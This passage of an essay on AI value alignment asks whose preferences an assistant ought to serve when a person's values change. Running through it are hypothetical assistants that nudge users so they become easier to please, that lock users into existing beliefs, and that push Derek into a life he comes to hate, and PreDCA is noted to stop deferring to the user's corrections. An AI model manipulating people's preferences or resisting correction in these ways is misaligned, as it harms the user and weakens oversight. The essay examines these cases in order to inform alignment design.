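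**Initial reward** ignores every later change in preferences, so it seems to remove any reason to cause one. Its best-known failure is lock-in. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and convert him again if he ever recovers. Relearning his preferences every year would not necessarily help, since a Bob whose beliefs the system has preserved will endorse the same thing each time. A therapy chatbot that learns from a client who currently approves of his unhealthy habits of thought would likewise keep encouraging them.

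Lock-in can be quite active. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a robot helps a human player who starts out caring only about the score and about delivering plates of soup. Doing a task makes her enjoy it more, so a single onion in the pot would move her halfway towards preferring onions. A robot that serves her initial preferences has a reason to block her way to the onions, even where adding one would raise the score. (A robot that maximises real-time reward would block the plates instead, because each soup needs three onions and only one delivery, and a player who loves onions therefore collects more enjoyment.)

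**Natural shifts reward** scores each step by the states the person would probably have been in without the learner. It closely resembles the counterfactual repair of Armstrong and colleagues, and like that repair it excludes any improvement the learner itself could bring about.

**Constrained real-time reward** lets people score each moment as they live it but rules out every policy that would alter the course of their cognitive states. This excludes all influence by definition, including the influence people want from a tutor or therapist. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy left is to do nothing.

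A learner with **myopic reward** does not consider the future, so it does not plan to exploit it. It still produces clickbait, and it will feed conspiracy theories to Bob if he already believes them. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In 2016, YouTube's recommender picked videos one at a time, but it did so by predicting how long the whole viewing session would last. When engineers repeatedly retrain such a system on the results of its own choices, each round improves its long-term strategy, and under mild assumptions it eventually adopts the strategy a far-sighted planner would have used from the start.

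**Privileged reward** treats one cognitive state as correct and uses its preferences throughout. That state could be an idealised one, as in the proposal to follow a person's extrapolated volition. This approach is sound if the designer chooses well, but it provides no method for choosing.

**ParetoUD** is the most cautious of the eight. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", which means that every version of the person prefers the policy to inaction. Suppose Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The stuck Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is best, but all three think that either is better than staying stuck, so the learner may encourage either career. The learner never has to compare how strongly different selves hold their preferences. The condition generalises the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposed test for nudges,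 that people should approve of them both before and after.

ParetoUD has two odd consequences for Ruth. First, the donations please one version of her and annoy another, and neither version's preferences can override the other's, so the result depends on what counts as doing nothing. The payments continue for ever if the bank makes them unless somebody stops them, but never start if the assistant has to make each one. Second, the condition covers every state Ruth could reach under some policy. A version of Ruth who only wants to see her balance rise can therefore veto the donations from the first day, even if Ruth would never become that version unless the assistant changed her.

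### The reluctant poet

A learner serving the initial person can have a reason to change him, even though initial reward leaves natural Bob alone. The case of Derek, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, shows this. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it would make him happy. He has done nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life and score it at −10 per step.

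An assistant that serves the initial Derek judges everything by his original ambition, so it talks him into poetry. It then keeps him writing, because it does not count the scores of the unhappy poet he becomes. The assistant gains from the poetry, and the change in his preferences is only a side effect. The paper notes that in similar examples the later person can be arbitrarily miserable.

Five of the eight objectives push Derek towards poetry. Natural shifts reward does so because he would have stayed ambitious if left to himself. Final reward encourages him until the last step and then stops, presumably so that he recovers his ambition before he does the scoring. Myopic reward also pushes him, as does privileged reward if the designer has privileged his ambitious state. Real-time reward does not push him because it counts the −10s.

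This matters for the riggability test because Derek's initial preferences are a fact about the world before the assistant acted. A rule that serves them is therefore uninfluenceable, provided that the assistant cannot tamper with the evidence. The assistant cannot choose its goal, but it still does best by changing Derek. Ruth's assistant could do something similar to serve her original instruction. Because a tenth of a larger salary is more money, it might steer her into a better-paid job that she comes to hate, and then discourage her from leaving.

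A criterion for which human the learner must serve therefore has to set a target that the learner cannot change, and also limit what the learner may do to the present person for the sake of their earlier self.

### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, Diana scores inaction at +10 and a nudge at −100. After exercising, she is energised and scores inaction at −100 and a nudge at +100. She then wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

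Diana's case has the same rewards as Bob's and the same transitions between the two states. Yet many people who think the system should leave Bob alone also think the trainer should get Diana off the sofa. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if every case has a right answer, it may not be recoverable from the states, actions, transitions and rewards. Any general objective receives identical inputs for Bob and Diana, so it must treat them alike, which is wrong for one of them if they deserve different treatment.

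Adding the person's cognitive state, θ, to the description of the world does not settle which moment's preferences count. The designer of a single reward function that takes θ as an input must still decide which view prevails when two cognitive states disagree, and the most natural reading of such a function turns it into real-time reward. Once someone has chosen an objective, the mathematics is straightforward, because the paper proves that any objective defined on a complete course of events can be turned into an ordinary Markov decision process by including the history in the state.

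A critic could say that Bob and Diana look alike only because the model omits what distinguishes them, such as that one is learning falsehoods and the other is exercising. The paper accepts that its argument depends partly on incomplete descriptions, but replies that designers will find it very hard to include everything relevant. That seems right for a general-purpose assistant, though less so for a narrow product such as a trainer. For a principal criterion, this means that the history h has to record what kind of influence each action was, as well as the sequence of Ruth's states and the assistant's actions under neutral labels. This raises the question of when a change of values is legitimate.

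Carroll and colleagues suspect that no definitive notion of the best policy exists when preferences change. But they point out that people with no theory of changing preferences still manage to help friends whose wishes change, and they think AI assistants might reach similarly acceptable compromises.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

It may be a mistake to serve the preferences of any single moment. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes that someone whose values will change should decide using a weighted average of her past, present and future values. He writes about people deciding for themselves, but an assistant could use the same formula on a person's behalf.

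Suppose Ruth's assistant compares two plans. Under the first, it leaves her as she is and keeps up the donations. Under the second, it nudges her until she cares only about her balance, and then stops them. The scores and weights here are invented:

| | Weight | Leave her and donate | Convert her and save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past Ruth | 0.2 | 10 | 0 |
| Present Ruth | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| The future Ruth that the plan produces | 0.3 | 6 | 9 |
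| Weighted total | | 6.8 | 4.7 |

The weights protect her here because the earlier Ruths dislike the second plan more than the future Ruth enjoys it. But the assistant can influence the future Ruth's score of 9. If it can make her so delighted by her balance that she scores the second plan at 20, the total becomes 0 + 2 + 6 = 8, and converting her becomes the higher-scoring plan. Any score above 16 would have the same effect. Fixing the weights in advance does not prevent this, and nobody can show that 20 is too high, because there is no common scale for the enthusiasm of different selves.

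The learner could also exploit the timing of a change in preferences. Suppose the rule gives equal weight to Ruth as she is in each of ten years, and that the donations are worth +10 to each yearly self who still supports them and −5 to each who does not. If she would have changed her mind after the eighth year, the average is (80 − 10)/10 = 7 and the donations are worth making. If the assistant brings the change forward to the end of the second year, the average is (20 − 40)/10 = −2 and they are not. The assistant has reversed the result without altering any weights, by increasing the number of yearly selves who agree with it.

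Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's framework a significant step forward but raise two difficulties. First, a person who reassesses the weights at every decision may fail to carry out her own plans. In the table, half the weight belongs to the Ruth of today, but in five years it will belong to a later Ruth, who may drop a plan that only narrowly won. Second, the weights may count some things twice. When natural Bob scores conspiracy theories at −100, that score probably already reflects how little he cares about the happiness of a future Bob who believes them.

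One could block both of the assistant's tricks by counting only the future selves Ruth would have had without the assistant. The weighted average would then be about as hard to exploit as the natural shifts reward, but it would also ignore any improvement the assistant caused.

### Keeping up with the person

A learner can also do harm by changing too slowly. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, start from the worry that personal assistants will hold people to their old values. They model a population in which every user has an assistant that keeps a running estimate of her values. If V is what she values now and M is the assistant's estimate, then:

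M(t+1) = (1 − λ) · M(t) + λ · V(t)

The learning rate λ determines how quickly the assistant forgets. If the user changes their mind suddenly and then doesn't change it again, an assistant with λ = 0.1 still has about 48 per cent of its original error after seven updates, while one with λ = 0.5 has less than 1 per cent.

Her values may not stay fixed, because the assistant also pulls them towards its estimate. At each step they move by α · (M − V), where α measures how strongly the assistant's behaviour affects her. If other influences push her values steadily in a new direction, these two rules imply that they eventually change at a fraction λ/(α + λ) of the speed they would have without the assistant. When α and λ are both 0.1, her values change at half that speed. Raising λ to 0.5 brings this to 83 per cent. This lock-in requires no motive, since it results from the assistant serving the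 values it remembers her having.

Tomašev and colleagues conclude from their analysis and simulations that assistants which adapt more readily may be preferable, and that a fixed strength of alignment can trap individuals and groups in values that no longer suit their circumstances. This is a good argument against relying on an old estimate of Ruth's preferences. It does not help with case D, because the assistant in their model can only pull people towards their own past values. It cannot pull them towards values that are easier to serve, and it has no score that it could raise by doing so. If an assistant had both that ability and such a score, rapid updating would make the nudged Ruth its principal almost as soon as she existed.

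The model includes a milder version of the danger, called a trust trap. The probability that someone uses her assistant depends only on how closely its estimate matches her values, so the estimate and her values can drift away from the world together while she keeps trusting the assistant. Ruth's assistant in case D would score very well by that measure.

The assistant also cannot always resolve a change in preferences by asking what a better-informed Ruth would want. In case A, she may simply have come to care more about her family; she has not found out that charity does no good.

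Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for an assistant with a broad remit, since they vary with time and context. Such an assistant should instead follow the standards of a good assistant, which everyone with a stake should help negotiate. This proposal is somewhat persuasive in case D. A decent financial adviser does not encourage greed in her clients to make them easier to please, and she can see why this would be wrong without a theory of changing selves. In the other three cases the proposal mostly postpones the decision, because a standard for good assistants would still have to specify whose instruction to follow when Ruth asks for the payments to stop. A program also has nothing to calculate until somebody writes the standard down.

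### The initial, current and final Ruth

The three simplest candidates for principal are Ruth as she was when she appointed the assistant, Ruth as she is when she gives an instruction, and Ruth as she will be at the end. Each can be defined in one line, so all three do well on the requirement for a formal rule. However, the initial Ruth's preferences become harder to estimate as the years pass, and the final Ruth's can only be forecast.

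| Case | Initial Ruth | Current Ruth | Final Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a year of reading | Donations continue, which is lock-in | Donations stop, as they should | Donations stop if she is likely to keep her new view |
| B: dementia | Donations continue, which is defensible | Donations stop, which is defensible | Depends on a Ruth who may no longer have a view |
| C: brain stimulation | Donations continue, which is defensible | Donations stop, which is defensible | Depends on whether the stimulator is on at the end |
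| D: daily nudges | Donations continue, and making her easier to please earns nothing | Donations stop, and the nudges pay | Donations stop, and the nudges pay even more |

Serving the initial Ruth is the safest choice in case D, though Derek's example shows how the assistant could still mistreat the present Ruth on the initial Ruth's behalf. In case A, this rule fails more badly each year as Ruth learns things she didn't know when she appointed the assistant.

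By contrast, the current Ruth gives a verdict in cases B and C that a reasonable person could accept, but her verdict depends on how she feels at the time, which the assistant may be able to affect.

Using the final Ruth's preferences looks attractive in case A, because someone who has had years to reconsider is a better judge than someone who has just closed the book. But Ruth's assistant has no natural last day. If the last day is the day she dies, the assistant must serve the preferences she has in her final illness. If it is the day the contract ends, whoever sets the date can choose which Ruth counts, and in case C setting it before or after a hospital appointment could reverse the result. Until then, the assistant must act on a prediction of what the final Ruth will think, and it has years to influence her so that the prediction comes true.

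## Fixing the principal before the learner starts

Ruth's assistant cannot change who she was before she switched it on. Several researchers have tried to use this fact by writing a mathematical description that picks out a person as she was at that moment. The initial-reward objective, which causes lock-in, also relies on Ruth as she was at the start, but it uses only the preferences she had then. The researchers' descriptions are meant to pick out the mind that produced those preferences, which also determines how she would have responded to arguments and events she had not yet encountered.

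A learner aimed at such a description would be uninfluenceable in Armstrong's sense. His example in *Uninfluenceable learning agents* is an AI that can either wait for a human to confirm its reward function or pick one at random, with the same odds either way. We can treat the human's answer as a fact that was there from the beginning if the AI learns only from the human, but not if it also counts its own random pick as an answer.

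### How PreDCA picks out the user

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, outlined the most detailed attempt in 2022, a protocol called Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA). The AI considers many hypotheses about the whole universe, each of which includes the AI as one object among others. Within each hypothesis, it finds the agents, works out which one is its user, infers what the user wants, and acts on that.

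It has to find programs before it can find agents. A program is running somewhere in the universe if the universe would look different had the program given a different output. If a robot turns left when the program outputs 0 and would have turned right if it had output 1, the program is running. Kosoy treats people as programs, so Ruth's outputs are what she says and does.

A program counts as an agent if it serves some fairly simple reward function, R, much better than chance would:

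g = −log₂ Pr(a random policy serves R at least as well)

agency score = g − K(R)

K(R) is the length in bits of the shortest description of R. Suppose only one random policy in 1,024 would serve "give a tenth to charity" as well as Ruth's behaviour does. Then g is 10, and if the reward function takes 6 bits to describe, the score is 4. "Do exactly what Ruth does" fits her better. Only about one random policy in a million would match her, so g is about 20. But listing everything she does also takes about 20 bits, so the score is roughly 0. Each extra point doubles the odds, so the AI should consider "give a tenth to charity" about 16 times as likely as "do exactly what Ruth does".

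The penalty for complexity can fail over a long life, because Ruth may make more choices than there are bits in a complete description of her brain. "Do whatever this brain would do" then gains more than the penalty takes away, and might beat every ordinary account of what she wants. Drawing the random policies from a distribution that favours simple ones should help, because an exact copy of her brain would then gain only about as much as the penalty takes away.

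The AI next looks for its precursors. An agent is a precursor if it could have followed some policy under which the AI's code would never have run. Ruth is a precursor of her assistant because she could have decided not to install it. The programmers are precursors too, and so is any burglar who could have smashed the server the night before. But an agent that exists only because of something the assistant did cannot be a precursor, so the assistant cannot create an easily pleased client and serve that instead.

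Kosoy's first version combined the wants of all the human precursors. She then suggested singling out the user by causal closeness. This relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the assistant shows Ruth one of eight messages, chosen at random. What she sees identifies the message exactly, so her observations carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about the assistant's action. A neighbour who notices only whether Ruth is smiling gets at most 1 bit.

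Influence also has to run the other way. Ruth's reply reaches the assistant within seconds, while the neighbour's opinion might reach it that evening, when Ruth repeats it. Roughly, the user is the precursor who completes this loop soonest after the AI starts. An AI's sensors pick up only part of what a person does, so Kosoy proposes setting a time limit within which only the user could have responded, then choosing the agent that shares the most mutual information with the AI.

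This works best if one person is alone in the room with a new machine. If Ruth's daughter sets up the assistant for her, the daughter may be the closest precursor during the first hour. A couple sharing a tablet might both qualify. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes a later version that discards any hypothesis containing several users or none, and leaves the extension to groups for others.

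### When the AI changes the user

Kosoy argues that even if the AI modifies people, there is no problem, because it will then detect only the unmodified ones as precursors. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* likewise argues that the AI in its version has no perverse incentive to modify the user, because it learns only from her past.

This is correct about the incentive it addresses. In case D, the Ruth who only wants to see her balance rise did not exist until after the assistant started, so no policy of hers could have prevented the assistant from running. The assistant gets no points for satisfying her, so it can no longer gain 2 points by nudging her.

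"No problem" is still too strong. An assistant that serves the original Ruth may have reason to change the present one, as Derek's assistant did when it talked him into a life of poetry that he came to hate. PreDCA protects the later Ruth only to the extent that the earlier Ruth cared about her.

The protection also depends on which moment counts as the AI's start. If a recommendation feed spent five years making Ruth greedier before she installed the assistant, the greedier Ruth is the precursor. Software updates raise the same problem because the definition refers to the AI's source code. If a rewritten assistant counts as a new AI, its precursor is Ruth as the old assistant left her. A company that wanted easily pleased customers could then influence them with one version and release a second version that takes the altered customers as its precursors.

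The assistant also has to reconstruct the earlier Ruth from photographs, purchases and old messages, which somebody could destroy or forge. An ideal learner would gain nothing by tampering with these records, because that would not change what she had wanted, but a nephew who hoped to inherit might gain a good deal. Defenders reply that tampering leaves traces that a very capable AI would notice. That may be true of one forged letter, but nobody has shown how much evidence can disappear before the reconstruction fails.

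The definition treats later changes that Ruth is entitled to make the same way as the assistant's nudges, because it does not depend on what changed her. In case A, the Ruth who has spent a year reading cannot prevent the assistant from having started either, so she is not a precursor.

Her new view can count in one way. Kosoy points out that even if the AI looks only at the user's past, it has access to her entire policy, including what she would do in situations she never faced. When Ruth installed the assistant, she was already someone who would change her mind after a year of good arguments. If the AI infers that she wanted her money to follow her considered judgement, the donations stop, but if it infers that she wanted a tenth of it to go to charity, they continue, and it treats her later change as an error or as a fact about a different person. Ruth never had to choose between these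 two goals before she installed the assistant, so her behaviour up to then may fit both equally well. The AI would then use the complexity penalty to choose the goal with the shorter description, and there is no reason to expect that Ruth would endorse that one.

Kosoy recognizes that people's preferences may shift over time. She starts with the simplest model, a person with one stable set of goals, and would extend it only if it proves inadequate. She also suggests that a person's successive selves might cooperate so well that they behave like a single agent. That seems plausible for someone who keeps her resolutions. But Ruth before case A and Ruth after it disagree about where the money should go, and the later Ruth has no obvious reason to cooperate.

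### Objections and replies

When Kosoy proposed the protocol, she listed several weaknesses, including that the definition of a precursor may have holes. Suppose a hypothesis makes it certain that Ruth installs the assistant. Asking what would have happened if she had not installed it contradicts the hypothesis, so the theory gives no usable answer. The definition could therefore miss the person who most clearly brought the AI into existence. Kosoy suggested also considering vaguer versions of the hypothesis, in the hope that one of them leaves Ruth's decision open.

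She also had no concrete plan for the classifier. A learner that favours simple hypotheses may give weight to the hypothesis that its world is a simulation. Under that hypothesis, whoever runs the simulation is a precursor and might be mistaken for the user. PreDCA was supposed to discard any hypothesis with a precursor that was clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. Recognising such precursors requires knowledge from outside computer science.

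The weakness that matters most for Ruth is that the AI stops deferring to her. Once it is confident that it has found its user and inferred what she wants, it follows her later instructions only as far as those inferred wants require. If it has misread her, she cannot correct it by telling it so. Kosoy doubts that anyone has defined deference well enough to build it in, and hopes that tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning would reduce the danger.

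Soto (2022), in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, worries about lock-in on a larger scale. PreDCA relies entirely on one formal account of what people want, which could wrongly count the many biases and local habits in their behaviour as values. Kosoy replied that she did not think lock-in was a meaningful concern. As Soto understood her, what matters is satisfying one's current preferences, which may already include a wish for humanity to keep learning. This is a reasonable answer for someone deciding today which AI to switch on, because she can only decide using her current preferences. But it doesn't address the situation of Ruth in case A, who has different preferences and has been billed for the donations.

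Much of the rest of their exchange was about whether the AI would find the right agent. Soto argued that the test for running programs detects which outputs the universe holds information about, which is slightly different from which programs are running. He imagined one program that searches for a model of a mathematical theory, which would show that the theory is consistent, and another that searches for a contradiction and simulates a person who gets an electric shock and screams if one turns up. If exactly one search will succeed, the result of either program reveals the result of the other, so the AI might find a person where there is only a search for a model. Kosoy answered that a real or simulated person produces many outputs besides the scream, and that the AI would find those only where a person exists, which Soto accepted.

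He also asked whether a simulator could place itself in a tighter causal loop with the AI than the human user is in. Kosoy replied that a convincing simulation has to include the user responding to the AI, so the user would stay within the time limit, and the AI would discard a hypothesis with two users. They agreed that a crude simulation of the user might cause trouble, because the AI might not recognize it as an agent. To Soto's more general worry that there are too many possible attacks to rule out, she replied that cryptographers face just as many and still prove that their protocols are secure. The comparison is fair as a statement of the goal, but PreDCA does not yet have such proofs.

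### What became of the proposal

Kosoy renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation and later Computational Superimitation. "Superimitation" means pursuing another agent's goals far more effectively than that agent could. The new version relies less on a classifier and more on a conjecture that two agents of the right kind, in the same universe and with similar starting assumptions and evidence, will form similar beliefs. If the conjecture holds, the AI would believe it was in a simulation only when its user had good reason to believe it too.

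In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy describes the protocol as informal and expects it to be worked out in a toy model, then in a more realistic one, before anyone implements it. Later progress has mostly been on the foundations. The original theory let an AI place only positive value on a computation taking place, so the theory could not represent a wish that some kind of suffering not happen. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) examines a version without that restriction. Kosoy's recent posts are mainly about learning theory, including how well a learner can do when its models leave some probabilities unspecified.

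She has also said that her research group, CORAL, hopes to build a superintelligence this way, but only if it has developed the theory much further and tested its assumptions on scaled-down models, and other projects are about to build an unaligned one. For Ruth's purposes, PreDCA remains a plan for writing a principal criterion, because nobody can yet apply its one-sentence definition of a precursor to a household.

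### Extrapolating from a starting person

Other researchers have also fixed a starting point and then tried to work out what the person there would want under better conditions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers, proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004. The AI starts from humanity as it is when the AI begins running, and works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. It acts only where these extrapolated wishes agree. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. The AI can work out that he would want box B by correcting that one belief, without a theory of who he might become.

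The other improvements are harder to pin down. Someone has to decide how much wiser the extrapolated people become, and with whom. Yudkowsky answers that the extrapolation should proceed as people would wish it to, but a programmer still has to choose the AI's first method for finding out what they would wish. The proposal also gives little guidance on managing one person's bank account. Humanity's extrapolated wishes are unlikely to agree on whether Ruth should support a charity or her family. They might agree only that she should decide, which leaves open which version of Ruth that means.

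In 2012 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published a formalisation of indirect normativity, the idea of defining a goal by the process that would produce it. Scientists would record how one person's brain responds to many inputs, and the definition would refer to a simple program that reproduces the recordings. It then supposes that this simulated person lives in a comfortable virtual environment with practically unlimited computing power. She can study, consult simulated colleagues and think for as long as she likes before writing down a reward function, which the real AI maximises. Nobody has to run the simulation, because its result is a mathematical fact that the AI can reason about, much as we can reason about a digit of π that nobody has computed. The AI cannot influence a mathematical fact, so it cannot tamper with the target.

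The designer still has to choose which books are in the library, who the person's colleagues are and when she should stop thinking, and these choices could all affect what she writes. The simplest program that fits the recordings also might not be a brain, which is the same worry Kosoy had about simulators.

Thinking for centuries would also alter the person doing it. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* argues that emulating a person is a promising route to alignment, but accepts that an emulation run for long enough could stop being aligned with the original. If the simulated Ruth spends a thousand years alone with a computer and emerges caring only about prime numbers, we need a criterion for identifying the principal to decide whether she still speaks for Ruth, and the formula was supposed to supply that criterion.

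Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, shortens the period over which the person can drift. *an evangelion dialogue explaining the qaci alignment plan* presents it as a goal that could be written entirely in mathematics. Suppose Ruth receives a large, distinctive data file one morning, before the AI exists, and produces another file by the evening. The two files mark an interval in the history of the world. The AI's goal refers to what the second file would have contained if the first had held a different question. A hypothetical answer can include notes and a further question, which go to Ruth on the same morning in another version of the day. A long chain of such days could produce a detailed instruction for the AI.

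Every link in the chain starts with the same rested Ruth, so she never spends a thousand years alone. Her notes can still drift from one link to the next, and she has to trust notes she does not remember writing. The designer chooses the first question, the length of the interval and the rule for ending the chain. The designer also has to define what it means to find a file inside a mathematical model of the universe and replace it with another without changing anything else. An AI would probably need to be far more capable than any human to reason usefully about such a goal, so the method offers little help to a modest savings assistant.

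All of these definitions are long and unfinished, and some people doubt that the approach can work at all. In a discussion of *the hard core of alignment is robustifying rl*, one participant calls it "nigh impossible" to specify the principal with mathematical precision and challenges readers to write a formula for their favourite human. The alternative proposed there is to specify the principal in ordinary language. A language model can already identify fairly well whom "Ruth, as she was in March" refers to, and the phrase is much shorter than any formula. The discussion also raises the risk that the learner could influence the phrase's meaning, because further training for reward could shift the model's interpretation towards whatever yields the most reward.

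### Wants that do not exist yet

A more basic objection is that the starting person may not yet have the values the learner is meant to infer. A reader of *Uninfluenceable learning agents* raised this with Armstrong by distinguishing narrow values from ambitious ones. Narrow values concern things like having a pleasant time and staying in control of one's AI systems, and most of them probably exist at the start. Ambitious values concern how the world should go in the long run. People form these by reflecting, so they cannot have caused what someone did before she reflected. A learner that tries to infer them from Ruth's early behaviour will produce an answer, but that answer will be partly made up by the learner.

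Another reader answered that the values are already implicit in the process Ruth's brain carries out, and that the simplest interpretation of that process should reveal them. Otherwise, this reader argued, she would have no reason to care now about what some long reflection would produce. The first reader replied that caring about one's own reflection is itself a narrow value. That seems right to me for most people, who want to think things through without knowing what they will conclude.

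Armstrong replied in terms of counterfactuals. Narrow values stay the same across many hypothetical situations, whereas ambitious ones depend heavily on the details of the situation. He also conceded that almost any learning process involving human interaction has problems with influence.

His reply suggests a practical check, which is to imagine a hundred versions of the year after Ruth installs the assistant, each with different books and friends. If she wants to keep her house in 98 of them and to keep donating in 55, her starting state determines fairly well whether she wants to keep the house but barely determines whether she wants to keep donating. If a learner still gave a definite answer about the donations, that answer would come from whoever chose the books.

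One could instead ask the starting Ruth how she wants to make up her mind, including whom she would like to talk to and what pressure she wants to avoid, and then learn from the hypothetical years that fit her description. These are the preferences she is most likely to have already. But this approach assumes that she is right about how to deliberate, and she may not be. For example, she might rule out all arguments from an AI because she cannot tell which ones are safe to hear, and so miss one that would have helped her.

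### Which Ruth the assistant would serve

In case D, each of these proposals gives the right target if it works as intended. The assistant cannot gain from a version of Ruth that did not exist when it started, but it may still mistreat that later version for the original Ruth's sake.

In case B, PreDCA would probably continue the donations, which is defensible. It could still take into account the later Ruth's distress at the monthly payment. If the earlier Ruth would have hated to be frightened and confused, the assistant has a reason to keep the payment out of her sight, or to stop it if that fails. QACI could put the question to the healthy Ruth directly, which comes close to letting her decide in advance.

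In Case C, whether the donations continue depends on when Ruth installed the assistant. If she installed it before her treatment, they continue. If she installed it a week after the doctors switched on the electrodes, the assistant must serve the Ruth who wants to spend freely, even if a later adjustment restores her old caution. Both verdicts on the donations are defensible, but the installation date is a poor reason for choosing between them.

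The proposals differ most in Case A. PreDCA stops the donations only if it infers that the original Ruth wanted her later judgement to count. Under Christiano's definition or Leake's, the hypothetical Ruth might consider the same arguments and reach the same view, in which case the donations stop. If she reaches a different view, the assistant overrules the actual Ruth in favour of a hypothetical one who never lived through that year.

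## Using psychological continuity as the rule

PreDCA, QACI and similar proposals tie the assistant to Ruth as she was at one moment, so it can overrule her after a year of honest reading has changed her views. A more permissive rule would pass authority from each day's Ruth to the next day's, if enough of her mind carries over. Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about how much is enough. They were mostly asking what makes someone numerically the same person, and Mary's case showed that answering that need not settle whose wishes count. Still, their best-known answer explains how someone can change almost completely and remain herself, which is roughly what the rule must allow Ruth to do.

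### From Locke's prince to Parfit's chains

John Locke tied identity to memory. In his story, a prince's soul enters a cobbler's body and brings the prince's memories with it. Locke expected everyone to agree that the resulting person is the prince and is accountable only for the prince's actions. He also held that a man cannot have committed a crime unless he now remembers it. Parfit understands a reluctance to punish people for acts they cannot remember, but he rejects the claim about identity because it implies that people cannot forget anything they did. He gives the example that he could not remember putting on his shirt that morning, though he had put it on.

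The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid sharpened the difficulty with a story that Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues retell in *One—But Not the Same*. A schoolmaster flogs a boy for robbing an orchard. The boy becomes a young officer who captures an enemy standard, and later a general. The officer remembers the flogging, while the general remembers capturing the standard but has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general is not the boy. This is impossible because identity is transitive, meaning that if x is y and y is z, then x is z.

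Parfit repairs the test by using chains of links and counting more than memories. A direct link also holds between an intention and the later act that carries it out, and between a belief, desire or character trait and its continued presence later on. Psychological connectedness means that such direct links hold, and it comes in degrees. It is strong when the number of links over a day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. The general may have almost no direct links to the boy, but most of his mind carried over from each day to the next, so he is psychologically continuous with the boy.

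On the full account, someone today is the same person as someone in the past if the two are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and no one else is continuous with the past person. Parfit gives three readings of "the right kind of cause". The Narrow version requires the normal cause, the Wide version accepts any reliable cause, and the Widest version accepts any cause.

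A climbing accident shows what the Narrow version excludes. A climber is knocked unconscious in a fall, and a companion later tells him what he shouted just before it. Years later he seems to remember the shout. He did hear it, but his apparent memory comes from the companion's story, so it is not a real memory. Parfit nevertheless prefers the wider versions. He compares continuity with an unusual cause to sight through an artificial eye, which would be just as good as ordinary sight even if someone refused to call it seeing.

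Under the Narrow version, character is also not continuous when abnormal interference, such as direct tampering with the brain, produces radical and unwanted changes. This condition probably would not protect Ruth from her assistant's persuasive messages, because Parfit counts natural responses to certain kinds of experience among the normal causes of change, and reading a message is an ordinary experience.

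### A list of a hundred traits

To apply the account, a program needs a list of traits to compare. Ruth's might include "cares about strangers", "remembers her wedding", "dislikes risk" and "intends to visit her sister in May". For n traits, let sᵢ(a, b) be 1 if trait i is the same on days a and b, and 0 if it is not. Connectedness is then the share of traits that match:

c(a, b) = (1/n) · Σᵢ sᵢ(a, b)

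The present Ruth counts as the principal if c(d − 1, d) ≥ θ for every day d since she appointed the assistant, and if nobody else meets the same condition. Here θ is the threshold for strong connectedness.

Suppose the list has 100 traits, and the assistant works down it, replacing one a day. Each day's Ruth is 99 per cent connected to the previous day's. After 100 days, every trait has been replaced, so c(0, 100) = 0, but she still satisfies the rule because the connection from each day to the next was always strong. If ordinary change altered one trait a day at random, about 37 of the original 100 would still be untouched after 100 days, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

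Parfit's threshold is far more permissive than this example needs. If 99 traits carry over on a normal day, the threshold requires only half that number, or 49.5. The assistant could replace 50 of the 100 traits today, which leaves 50 in place, and the other 50 tomorrow without breaking the chain. Parfit wanted an account on which an old man is the same person as the boy he used to be. A generous threshold suits that purpose, but it is a poor safeguard against someone who wants to replace the old man.

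Comparing consecutive days causes two practical problems. If an infection leaves Ruth delirious for a week and she then recovers completely, the gap in the chain permanently ends her authority. The program can avoid this by letting a new day link back to any earlier day it accepted. The other problem is noise. Keswani and colleagues found that people sometimes answer the same question differently from one week to the next. If ten of Ruth's hundred traits seem to change whenever somebody measures them, nobody will notice one real change a day. After fifty days, comparing her with her original self would make the fifty real changes obvious, but the rule never does this.

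The list is also open to dispute. The philosopher Marya Schechtman objects that a tally of separate links leaves out how a person holds them together in one life. Even someone who accepts a tally must decide whether "generous" is one trait or ten, and counting it as ten gives generosity ten times the influence on the result.

### Tightening the rule

A designer could compare Ruth with her original self, limit how fast she may change, or weight some traits more than others. To test these repairs, suppose five of the hundred traits support her giving. In the first history, she changes all five in the last month of her year of reading. In the second, the assistant's nudges change the same five, one a month. In the third, twenty years of ordinary life gradually change fifty of the other traits, and she keeps giving.

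| Rule | Reading changes the five | Nudges change the five | Twenty years change fifty others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity: at least half the traits carry over each day | Accepts Ruth | Accepts Ruth | Accepts Ruth |
| Distance: at least 70 of the original 100 remain | Accepts Ruth | Accepts Ruth | Rejects Ruth |
| Rate cap: no more than two traits change in a month | Rejects Ruth | Accepts Ruth | Accepts Ruth |
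| Weights: the five count 0.1 each, the other 95 share 0.5, and at least 0.7 must remain | Rejects Ruth | Rejects Ruth | Accepts Ruth |

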